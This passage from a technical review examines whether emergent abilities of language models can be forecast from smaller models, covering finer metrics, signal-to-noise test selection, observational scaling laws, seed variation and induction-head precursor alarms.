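Two groups have found that emergence on MMLU persists under a finer metric. Snell and colleagues still saw performance stay flat and then rise when they replaced accuracy with a continuous metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found the same in models they had trained themselves.

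Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on twelve tasks. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as pretraining loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K and the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval), scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 nats. For MMLU and C-Eval, they also plotted the probability of the right answer, which began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did.

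Du and colleagues argue that the Brier score's improvement before that point was not progress on the task. On the standard Brier score, where lower is better, a model that gives each of four options a 25% probability scores 0.75, and more confident guessing scores worse. The models' scores fell towards 0.75 before the threshold and dropped below 0.75 only after it, so the early improvement could have come entirely from less confident guessing.

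Du and colleagues make a similar objection to Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that emergence in the LaMDA models disappeared on BIG-Bench under the Brier score. They think the published scores are divided by the number of answer options. If so, only the largest model beats uniform guessing on the four tasks shown, so the ability would still appear suddenly. The objection is plausible, but it depends on their guess about the division.

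A smooth metric can also measure something other than the ability. Xia and colleagues reported smooth improvement in how well models predict the right options on BIG-Bench. Du and colleagues point out that the same models were also getting better at predicting the wrong options, and that the two trends diverged only late in training. A forecaster can easily extrapolate such a metric, but also needs to know how it relates to accuracy above the threshold, where the fit set has no models. The forecaster has to estimate that relation from other tasks or model families, and it may not carry over.

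The evidence for GSM8K is weaker than for MMLU, because Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match on 1,319 questions. A model that solves one problem in 10,000 attempts would look the same as one that never succeeds. More sampling might show that progress on GSM8K begins earlier.

Performance on exact-match tasks can change abruptly even under a continuous metric. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks on addition with different random seeds and recorded the highest loss on any token of the answer, a metric that changes continuously with the network's probabilities. The scores still fell into separate good and bad clusters. A smooth average over many runs can therefore hide a jump in each run.

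The four thresholds near 2.2 nats raise another possibility, that a forecaster could take the threshold for a new test from similar tests. Other models do not support this. In OpenLLaMA, Snell and colleagues found a GSM8K threshold 0.17 nats above the one for MMLU, a difference of about five times in compute at the LLaMA 2 rate used earlier. (The absolute values can't be compared between the two studies, because the training text and tokenizers differ.)

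### Choosing tests with more signal and less noise

More recent work tries to get more information out of small models by improving the tests or the scoring. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to tell whether a test can distinguish small models. The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a set of models trained with similar compute, divided by their average score. The noise is the standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints of a training run, also divided by the average.

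One study used models with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, and it compared 25 datasets in all. The small models ranked the datasets correctly more often on tests with a higher signal-to-noise ratio, with a correlation of 0.79 across tests. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor of how often the ranking was correct. In a second experiment, the study fitted scaling laws to small models and predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tests. The prediction error tended to be larger on tests where the large model's score was noisier, with a correlation of 0.65.

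A high ratio can arise by chance. If 25 equally good models differ only through normally distributed noise, the gap between the best and worst is about four standard deviations, so a ratio near 4 is no evidence of a real difference. The noise is also large enough to matter for the detection limits calculated earlier. On ARC Challenge, scores ranged over 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. Averaging several checkpoints reduces this scatter without further training, and Heineman and colleagues found that it improved predictions.

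These correlations pool all the tests and do not isolate cases where every fitted model was at chance, so they do not show how far ahead an emergent ability can be predicted. When every fitted model is at chance, the forecaster would mainly learn from the ratio that the test is uninformative at that size. Heineman and colleagues also recommend metrics such as perplexity, which is based on loss, when these have a better ratio than accuracy. That makes small models easier to compare, but the forecaster still has to relate perplexity to success on the task.

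### Measuring how well a model follows an expert's solution

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* deals more directly with tasks that small models cannot solve. The researchers show a model a solution by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and record how well it predicts each token, rather than asking it for an answer. A model that cannot find a solution may still predict the crucial steps of one it is given. The method combines ten statistics, such as the rank the model gives to the expert's token, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving rare ones more weight. The model only has to read each solution once to produce all 80 resulting proxy metrics.

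The paper reports three kinds of test:

- The first ranked 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six difficult tests. The researchers chose a combination of proxies using accuracy on four of the tests, then ranked the models on the other two. The rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.81 on average, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. A single proxy reached only 0.54.
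- The second ranked 25 training texts for a 1-billion-parameter model, using models with 4 to 90 million parameters. The proxies matched the quality of direct evaluation with roughly 10,000 times less compute.
- The third forecast accuracy later in a training run from early checkpoints, over an 18-fold range of compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

None of these figures measures a lead over an emergence threshold. The first test requires models that already differ in accuracy, so the models used for fitting were not all at chance. The second predicts which text is better, which a forecaster can get right without knowing when either model will pass a threshold. The 18× in the third is the gap between the early checkpoints and the later accuracy. It would count as a lead only if the early checkpoints were all at chance and the forecast included the onset. The results make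 expert solutions a promising signal to back-test on emergent tasks, particularly where sampling would take too many attempts.

### Which tasks allow a lower cutoff?

A finer metric is most likely to lower the cutoff when a task has a long answer with parts that a model can learn gradually, and when guessing almost never works. Arithmetic and short programs are examples. The forecaster can measure the probability of each token if only one answer is acceptable, and sample complete answers if many are. The sampling experiments suggest that models can provide useful information at much less compute than the visible onset, but the forecasts cover only a factor of 2.5.

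On multiple-choice knowledge tests, a finer metric alone is unlikely to help a forecaster much. MMLU performance stays flat on several finer metrics, and the smoother scores can improve for reasons unrelated to choosing the right option. Separating easy questions from hard ones, as Wu and Lo do, adds information that the overall score lacks, and fine-tuning adds more. No metric based on the answers can help with a task like parity, where partial knowledge is useless.

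Many tasks that matter for safety may involve both gradual and sudden improvement. An agent carrying out a long plan may improve steadily at each step, which favours a finer metric, but it may also need one ability that appears suddenly. To check for a usable signal, a forecaster can also score the small models' outputs against the answers to other questions in the same test. If the outputs match the right answers no more often than these mismatched ones, the apparent progress comes from guessing or from learning the format. If the difference grows steadily with model size, the small models show a trend that can be extrapolated, although a faster mechanism may still make the ability emerge earlier than the trend predicts.

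## How far do extrapolations reach when the fit includes models above chance?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's performance on programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The longest lead from fine-tuning was only 4.3×. But the smaller models could already solve those problems some of the time, and when the fit includes models above chance, forecasters only have to extend a rise that has already begun. Several methods do this fairly well, but their results provide much less evidence about whether we can predict where a rise will start.

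### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI first used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's loss on a collection of its own code, from models with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. To predict an ability, it turned to HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems introduced earlier, and fitted

−mean(log pass rate) = α × C^(−k),

where C is training compute, α and k are constants, and the mean is taken over a chosen set of problems. If a model never solves a problem, the logarithm of its pass rate is minus infinity, so a single such problem would make the average useless. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every fitted model solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

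OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. The published plot covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reports that the predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

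The factor of 1,000 is therefore the compute gap between the fitted models and the target, not between the fitted models and an emergence threshold. Guessing almost never produces a working program, so a model that solves a problem even once in thousands of attempts is above chance. The result thus supports the idea behind PassUntil over a much wider range of compute. OpenAI does not state how many attempts it allowed, so it is unclear how close to zero the lowest pass rates were. The 15 problems it left out were the most likely to resemble an emergent ability.

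OpenAI also gives an example of a trend that would have misled a forecaster. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model judges whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Performance fell with size across three earlier OpenAI models, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The fall and recovery resemble the U-shape that Wu and Lo found on hard questions.

### Observational scaling laws

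Few organisations can train a series of models for a forecast, and the public series are short. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combine many series instead. Their difficulty is that some developers get much more ability out of the same compute than others, so they place models on a common scale of measured ability. The method has five steps:

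1. Collect the scores of many models on standard tests. Ruan and colleagues used 77 models from 21 families and eight tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.
2. Reduce the eight scores to three numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the variation between models. Three components captured about 97% of it, and the first alone captured nearly 80%.
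3. Within each family, fit a straight line that relates each component to the logarithm of training compute.
4. Fit a sigmoid that relates the three components to the score on the target task: score = h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + a). Here σ is the standard sigmoid, S₁ to S₃ are the components, and the remaining letters are constants to be estimated.
5. Use the line for one family, Llama 2, to express each model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

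The first component measures general ability and has positive weights on all eight tests. The second mostly separates mathematics and programming from common-sense questions, and the third mainly reflects programming.

In the third step, compute explains more than 90% of the variation in the first component within each family, but the slopes of the fitted lines differ a lot. A tenfold increase in compute raises the first component by 0.52 in Llama 2 but by only 0.13 in OPT, an older series from Meta. Ruan and colleagues treat these as differences in efficiency. Another possible cause is that the first component gives its largest weights to GSM8K and MMLU, which are themselves emergent. All the OPT models score between 24% and 27% on MMLU, so the component may rise faster in a family that has passed the MMLU threshold. If so, a line fitted below that threshold would be too shallow to extend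 past it.

The reported tests largely avoid this problem, because they do not use the lines to predict how good a larger model will be. Ruan and colleagues predict a held-out model's target score by putting that model's own scores on the standard tests into the sigmoid, so the model must already exist. They state this explicitly in a revision of the paper, and note that the method does not translate to pretraining in the same way as ordinary scaling laws. A developer who wants to know how much compute an ability will require also has to extrapolate the components from compute.

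They tried forecasting directly from compute within a single family and found that it usually takes at least five models. Their two examples were Qwen1.5 on non-arithmetic tasks and OPT on arithmetic. Each family gave an accurate forecast on one task but not on the other.

### The forecasts on four emergent tasks

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, Persian-QA, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The default cutoff was 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute used to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which left 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing.

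At that cutoff, many of the fitted models were already nearly perfect at arithmetic. To make the forecast less trivial, the researchers lowered the arithmetic cutoff to a quarter of the default, or 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. They also removed GSM8K from the standard tests because its problems involve arithmetic.

The table compares the method with a sigmoid fitted to training compute alone. The errors, in percentage points, are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Ruan and colleagues report for the held-out models.

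| Task | Cutoff | Error, compute alone | Error, observational law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 11 | 6 |
| Persian-QA | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 35 | 10 |

The observational law is clearly better on every task, but the comparison favours it. It uses each held-out model's own scores on the standard tests (eight, or seven for the arithmetic tasks), while the baseline uses only the model's compute. Much of the law's advantage may come from the information these scores give about which models turned out well.

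The researchers also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They judged the extrapolations accurate. This is good evidence that they did not tune the formulas to the original test models. On another task, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, the forecast predicted the rise but not its exact course, possibly because the standard tests do not cover the skills the task needs.

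In a similar test, Ruan and colleagues predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from weaker models on AgentBench, a collection of tasks for agents, which are systems that act over many steps. The test shows that the method depends little on compute, since the training compute of GPT-4 and Claude 2 is not public. For the same reason, we can't calculate how much more compute they used than the weaker models.

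### Which of the fitted models were above chance?

Ruan and colleagues conclude that poorly performing models are enough to forecast emergent abilities. Wu and Lo object that such fits usually include models past the threshold. Both can be true, because a model that performs poorly can still be well above chance. Ruan and colleagues describe the fitted models' performance as "only slightly above random".

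The published curves plot scores against Llama 2 compute, so they show how far above chance a Llama 2 model trained with exactly the cutoff compute is expected to score. Scores are scaled so that guessing gets about zero and perfect performance gets 100. The curves also show the compute at which the score reaches 5 points, which roughly marks when the ability becomes visible.

| Task | Score at the cutoff | Compute at 5 points | Lead over that onset |
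|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 9 points | 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.5× |
| Persian-QA | 2 points | 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.8× |
| Three-digit subtraction | 16 points | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.6× |
| Two-digit multiplication | 18 points | 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.2× |

On three of the four tasks, the lead is below 1×, so the fit includes part of the rise and Wu and Lo's objection is right. Persian-QA comes much closer to a forecast from chance. The curve typically misses the fitted models' scores by 1.3 points, so a score of 2 points is barely distinguishable from that error.

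GPT-J, BLOOM-7B1 and OPT-13B each used between 1.4 and 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the arithmetic cutoff. Combining the formula's published weights with the models' published test scores gives estimates of about 25, 16 and 0 points on three-digit subtraction, and 20, 15 and 7 points on two-digit multiplication. These are fitted values, with typical errors of 8 points for subtraction and 5 for multiplication. They suggest that some of the fitted models had already acquired the ability while others with about the same compute had not, which also explains why compute alone predicts so badly across model families.

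Persian-QA allows a rough comparison with Wu and Lo, who placed the threshold at 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP by eye and whose lowest cutoff was 7.9 × 10^22. The curve from Ruan and colleagues, fitted up to nearly the same cutoff, reaches 5 points at 2.3 × 10^23. This close agreement, at a lead of about 2.4×, depends on the choice of 5 points, since the curve reaches 3 points at 1.4 × 10^23 and 10 points at 4.9 × 10^23. The two studies also measure compute differently, because Wu and Lo did not convert it to a Llama 2 scale.

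Even on Persian-QA, a few of the fitted models may have been past the onset. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model trained partly on synthetic text, was trained with only 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP but solves 49% of HumanEval, more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Without counting its GSM8K score, the formula gives it 2.6 points on Persian-QA. A GSM8K score above 23%, which seems likely for a model this good at programming, would take it past 5 points. Ruan and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals can be wide when very few fitted models are above chance, citing Persian-QA as the example.

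Phi-2 also shows why a compute cutoff can mislead when the fit set mixes model families. Forecasters studying a less efficient family can learn from a more efficient one that already has the ability at lower compute. Forecasters studying the most capable models have no such family to learn from. Phi-2's compute is understated because it leaves out the compute that other models used to generate its synthetic training text.

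### Why a few points above chance matter so much

Including models from the early part of the rise lets a forecaster estimate its midpoint. Suppose accuracy follows a sigmoid in log compute from 0 to 100%, and one model scores 10% while another, trained with three times the compute, scores 20%. Accuracy then reaches 50% at 6.5 times the larger model's compute. If each score could be off by up to one point, the estimate ranges from 4.4 to 12 times.

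Two weaker models on the same curve score 2% and 4.4%, and the midpoint is at 65 times the compute of the larger one. If each score is off by one percentage point, the estimate could be as low as 6 times, or so high that the rise would never come in practice. Measurement error of this size makes the forecast almost worthless when scores are around 2%, though it is tolerable around 10%.

Ruan and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the cutoff on the same four tasks. Test error fell from high to low as the cutoff rose, and it fell at lower cutoffs with the observational law than with compute alone. In seven of eight comparisons, the law's error over the whole range of cutoffs was much lower. This is close to a search for the lowest sufficient cutoff, but it measures the average error in accuracy on all the held-out models, which can be low even when a forecast misplaces the onset.

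They also tried to find the lowest usable cutoff for each of three emergent tasks, and obtained reasonable forecasts at 2.5 × 10^22, 8.4 × 10^22 and 8 × 10^21 FLOP. The second value is the default, so they did not lower the cutoff on that task. The cutoffs differ by a factor of ten even with one method and one collection of models, which is further evidence against a single bound for all tasks.

### Choosing a small set of models

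Running a new test on 47 models takes time, so Ruan and colleagues looked for a smaller set that would give nearly the same forecast. They chose the set that minimises

Tr(SᵀS × (S_MᵀS_M)^(−1)),

where S lists the components of all the available models, S_M lists those of the chosen ones, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. For a linear regression, this quantity is proportional to the expected squared error across all the models. Forecasters call it the V-optimality criterion. In practice it favours models with varied strengths, since models that resemble each other add little information. It uses only the standard test scores, so a forecaster can choose the set before running the new test.

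Ruan and colleagues added or removed whole families at a time, always kept Llama 2, and checked every combination within the budget. In a forecast of GSM8K scores with different prompting methods, 12 of the 47 models gave almost the same accuracy as the full set. Randomly chosen sets did much worse, even with 16 or 20 models. For a forecaster limited to models of about 7 billion parameters, they recommend a set of eight:

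- the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Llama 2, Qwen and MPT
- the 1.3- and 6.7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-Coder
- Phi-1.5 and Phi-2

The criterion is less suitable for forecasting emergence because it assumes a straight line. On a sigmoid, a given difference in ability changes the score about 1/25 as much at 1% accuracy as at 50%. Models near chance therefore contribute much less information than the criterion assumes. A set of models chosen for an emergent task should include more from just below the cutoff, where any rise would first be visible.

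### How often do ordinary tests scale predictably?

Extrapolation can fail even when the fitted models are above chance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. For only 18 of them (the 39% quoted at the start), performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of pretraining loss. On the other 28, performance fell with scale, changed direction, was too noisy, showed no trend or improved abruptly.

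The 61% is not a failure rate for forecasts, because Lourie and colleagues count an abrupt rise as irregular even when a sigmoid might predict it. Some of the tasks with no trend may also have thresholds beyond the largest model in the study.

A good fit in one study also may not carry over to another. The researchers compared ten tasks that two groups had used, measuring the loss of both groups' models on the same text. Three tasks showed clearly different trends between the studies. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study but followed a clean line in the other, possibly in part because the number of answer options differed. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the study whose models covered a narrower range of loss.

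The choice of text for measuring loss matters too. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama corpus seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when researchers measured loss on C4, but later when they measured it on computer code. A threshold stated as a loss therefore means little unless the forecaster also specifies the text. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers must check for a predictable trend in their own setting before relying on one.

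### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

More controlled experiments give better results. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and evaluated them on twelve tests. They kept the number of training tokens at 20 per parameter and fitted

−log(Q) = A / C^α,

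where Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and A and α are constants for each test. This is almost the same law that OpenAI used for HumanEval, except that it takes the logarithm after averaging over problems.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted a law that predicts accuracy directly from training compute. They used runs with between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. A broken neural scaling law with one break had a higher average error, 2.5 points, but was more accurate on six of the twelve tests. They report that direct prediction extrapolates better than predicting loss first and converting it to accuracy, because errors from the two steps add up.

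The fit uses only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were noisy enough to distort it. This excludes the runs a forecaster would have below the threshold. The lead is therefore below 1× by construction, and the factor of 6.7 measures how well the law extrapolates a rise that is already visible.

The noise near chance comes partly from the formula. As Q approaches zero, its logarithm changes quickly, so a small error in accuracy becomes a large error in the quantity being fitted. If a model happens to score below chance, Q is negative and has no logarithm.

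Krajewski and colleagues then varied the number of tokens per parameter and fitted separate terms for model size and training data. The average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points. Separate terms are useful because two models trained with equal compute can score differently if one is larger and the other is trained for longer, and a cutoff stated only in FLOP doesn't account for this.

Developers may also care more about the best model a given amount of compute could produce than about the typical one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates this upper limit for models trained further after pretraining, and validates it across model generations. The upper limit is arguably the better target for an early warning, since the first model to acquire a dangerous ability is unlikely to be typical.

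### A neural network that forecasts scores

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network, NeuNeu, trained to predict a language model's later test scores. NeuNeu receives the scores so far, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities the language model gives to 256,000 tokens of text. A scaling law normally uses only the average loss, which doesn't show whether the model has improved a little on every token or a lot on a few.

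The researchers trained NeuNeu on 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 training datasets, with scores on 66 tasks. They then used it to predict the rest of new runs from the first 20%, extrapolating to up to five times as much compute. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points. Logistic curves relating accuracy to loss had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true future loss.

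NeuNeu's advantage was greater on unfamiliar models. On Pythia and a model that was not a standard transformer, logistic curves and broken scaling laws had errors about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models. NeuNeu's 80% intervals also contained 77.6% of the true scores, close to the intended share. By comparison, Snell and colleagues' 90% intervals missed two of four thresholds.

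However, the average error over 66 tasks is a weak test of whether a forecast can predict emergence. Missing a 30-point jump on one task entirely adds less than half a point to the average. And when models stay at chance on a task, a forecast that always predicts chance is nearly perfect. In the data that Ruan and colleagues collected, for example, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model scores 26% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, so a forecast of no progress would look very accurate.

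### Could these methods start from chance?

Most of these methods cannot get useful information from the fitted scores when all of them are at chance. The laws that OpenAI and Krajewski and colleagues used take the logarithm of the score, so it must be above zero. The observational law can take such scores, but fitting it to them cannot determine how the standard tests relate to the target task, because when the target score does not vary, any weights that predict a score near zero fit equally well.

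The published curves suggest that borrowing the weights from a similar task that has already emerged would be risky, even when both tasks are arithmetic. Three-digit subtraction needs 2.6 times as much compute as two-digit multiplication to reach 5 points, but then rises so much faster that multiplication needs 2.4 times as much compute as subtraction to reach its midpoint. A curve borrowed from either task would misplace both the onset and the midpoint of the other.

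NeuNeu is more promising in this respect because it learns from many tasks and can accept a flat record of scores. When the researchers withheld 13 of the 66 tasks from its training, it still predicted those tasks more accurately than the baselines did. If tasks that are about to emerge leave some trace in the token probabilities, NeuNeu might learn to recognise it. But its training data came from models with at most 1 billion parameters, smaller than any of the OpenLLaMA models in which Snell and colleagues located thresholds. It would probably need records from larger models that cross those thresholds to learn what precedes them. A fair test would have to withhold both the tasks and the part of each run where scores begin to rise.

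## Can emergence be forecast within a single training run, and does the random seed matter?

Most public model series contain one training run per size. A single run can mislead a forecaster because the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of its training data, affects whether and when a model learns an ability. Some models succeed at a task while others of the same size fail, so the emergence threshold is a range of compute. Within one run, a forecaster can sometimes predict the onset by watching for an earlier change inside the model. Two 2026 preprints do this for one ability, with a lead of only about 1.2×.

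### Repeating the same run hundreds of times

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers of several sizes, with 200 copies of each size on addition and 250 on counting. Copies of the same size and task differed only in their seed. They trained the addition models on problems of length 35 or less and tested them on problems of length 40.

At the smallest size, every run failed. At many larger sizes, the scores fell into the good and bad clusters described earlier. A curve drawn from one run per size jumps when the runs move from the bad cluster to the good one, and it can climb steadily if they stay in the same cluster. Zhao and colleagues found seeds that gave each kind of curve.

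Averaging over seeds also moves the apparent threshold. Suppose 10% of runs at some model size score 100% and the rest score zero. The average is 10%, so the ability seems to have emerged, although a typical run scores zero. On addition, the most common score jumped at one model size. The average rose more gradually, mostly because a growing share of runs succeeded.

The split into two clusters was sudden. It appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, at sizes well below those where most runs succeeded. In principle, a forecaster could get an early warning by training many small models and looking for rare successes. But each attempt is a whole training run, and if one run in five succeeds, a forecaster needs 11 runs for a 90% chance of seeing a success. Training a single model at the threshold may take less compute than that. Extra seeds don't help below the minimum size.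 For example, one-layer models never learned to count beyond their training length, however wide they were.

Repeating the pretraining of a large language model costs too much, so for MMLU the researchers continued training existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They first reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 seeds per mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some of the smaller models scored near zero and others scored 25% or more, while all the larger models scored around chance or better.

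These clusters mainly separate models that give a valid option from models that do not. Random guessing scores 25%, so a model in the better cluster may know none of the answers. Wu and Lo's score, which uses only the listed options, would probably remove much of the difference. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether separately pretrained models would form clusters that differ in knowledge.

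A grammar task gives better evidence. Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch with 80 random seeds to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. The three-layer models' scores on new sentences centred on about 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule. The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

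### The threshold as a distribution

If runs with equal compute can differ this much, the forecaster needs to know the probability that a run with a given amount of compute acquires the ability. The table shows an invented example with five model sizes, each using twice the compute of the one before. The last column gives the chance that the ability first appears at that size when there is one run per size.

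| Compute relative to the middle size | Share of runs that succeed | Chance of the first success here |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5% | 5% |
| 1/2 | 20% | 19% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% |
| 2 | 80% | 30% |
| 4 | 95% | 7% |

A forecaster who knew the middle column exactly would predict the middle size and be within a factor of two 87% of the time, which is below the 90% in the earlier example of a sufficient cutoff. Raising the cutoff would not help, because the remaining uncertainty comes from chance variation in future runs.

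More generally, suppose the thresholds of different runs follow a normal distribution on the log10 scale, with standard deviation s. If the forecast has its own independent error with standard deviation f and no bias, it meets a 90% requirement only when

1.645 × √(s² + f²) ≤ ε.

For a tolerance of a factor of two (ε = 0.3), the combined standard deviation can be at most 0.18, or a factor of about 1.5 in compute. If s alone exceeds 0.18, no cutoff is sufficient for a single run. The forecaster can still try to predict the median threshold, but a back-test needs several runs per size because the threshold in one run may be far from the median.

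An early warning of a dangerous ability should target the lower end of the distribution, not the median. If 5% of runs at a given amount of compute acquire the ability, and ten developers each train one such model, the chance that at least one model has it is about 40%.

### Onset during a run and onset across model sizes

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examines how the random seed affects real language models, using Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds per size. In one task, the model must continue a sequence of numbers when it repeats. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing still varied between seeds.

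This result connects the onset of an ability during training with its onset across model sizes. Suppose developers train models of every size for the same number of steps. A finished model has the ability if it learned it before the last step and did not lose it later. If larger models learn sooner, more of them learn the ability before training ends, so it appears to emerge with size. Longer training could move the apparent threshold to a smaller size.

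But some models are too small to learn the ability no matter how long they train. In four Pythia models, Dong tracked one few-shot skill, working out labels from examples in the prompt. The compute figures below use C ≈ 6ND and about 2.1 million tokens per step.

| Parameters | Onset | Compute at onset |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | none by step 143,000 | above 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP |
| 160 million | step 12,400 | 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP |
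| 410 million | step 3,933 | 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP |
| 1 billion | step 3,822 | 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP |

The smallest model never learned the skill, even with six times the compute that the 410-million-parameter model needed to learn it. The compute threshold for a skill therefore depends on how developers divide compute between model size and training length.

The onset in one run can be used to predict the onset in a larger model if the skill emerges after about the same number of steps in both. Extrapolating from the 410-million-parameter model would have predicted the largest model's onset to within 3%, at a lead of 2.4×. But the smaller model already had the skill, so this would not be a forecast from chance-level performance. Extrapolating from the 160-million-parameter model would have put the onset more than three times too late, and the smallest model had no onset to extrapolate. Dong reports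 only one value per model size, so the seed may explain some of these differences.

### Induction heads as a test case

Most work on forecasting within a run concerns induction heads, the attention heads that carry out induction. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. The mechanism has two steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, attaches to each token information about the one before it. This marks "Lovelace" as following "Ada".
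2. At the second "Ada", the induction head searches for a token marked as following "Ada". It finds "Lovelace" and makes it a more likely prediction.

The second step depends on the first, which makes the previous-token head a natural precursor. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) checked the order in public checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. The previous-token head came first in all three. In OLMo-2, it was present after 1 billion training tokens, when the model could not yet continue repeated sequences.

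Howe had only one run of each configuration, so the public checkpoints cannot show whether the precursor predicts differences between seeds. Induction appeared at about the same point, 2.1 billion tokens, in all five Pythia models that Howe examined. Testing forecasts for individual seeds required new runs.

### Forecasting each seed separately

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language that contains repeated passages. The alarm triggered when a first-layer attention head's previous-token score reached 0.10. The ability counted as present when the model's advantage in predicting repeated text was at least 2 nats in two consecutive measurements.

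Onsets ranged from step 5,650 to step 7,400. The alarms went off in almost the same order as the onsets (rank correlation 0.977), with a median warning of 975 steps. Training loss ranked the runs equally well, but only 50 steps before the onset.

Howe used 15 of the runs to set the width of a prediction interval and the other 15 to test it. The intervals were 300 steps wide, about a sixth of the range across seeds, and were meant to contain 90% of onsets. Howe then ran three blind tests, each with the rule fixed in advance.

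| Test | What changed | Onsets inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | nothing | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | a different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| Third blind test | a new learning rate | 5 of 5 |

The rule changed before the third test. The first version predicted onset 975 steps after the alarm, but halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay between alarm and onset. Howe then looked back over 80 runs and found that the alarm typically came at 84.3% of the time to onset. The new rule therefore predicts onset between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. This rule has been checked on new data only in the third test's five runs. All five predictions were correct, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

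Howe also tested for false alarms, which studies of emergence rarely do. Ten models trained on text without repetition and five had only one layer, so none could develop induction. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15. Howe then designed a language in which knowing the previous token is useful even without induction. The alarm went off in all ten runs on this language where induction could not form. Also requiring an early improvement on repeated text removed all ten false alarms, although zero out of ten is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 26%. Ordinary text probably resembles this second language, since the last two words predict the next one better than the last word alone, so the precursor alone is unlikely to be a reliable alarm in a real language model.

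### How much warning is 84%?

Within a run, an alarm that comes 84.3% of the way to emergence gives a lead of 1/0.843, or about 1.2×. If an ability appeared on day 60, the warning would come around day 51. That could be enough time for a developer to pause the run, but the developer must already be training the model to get this warning.

A rule with no skill can match this lead at the same accuracy. A forecaster who predicted at every checkpoint that the ability would appear within the next 23% of training would be right for the last 18% of the way to onset, but wrong at every earlier checkpoint and in every run where the ability never appears. The precursor adds information because it usually stays low until onset is near.

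### A fixed ratio in public models

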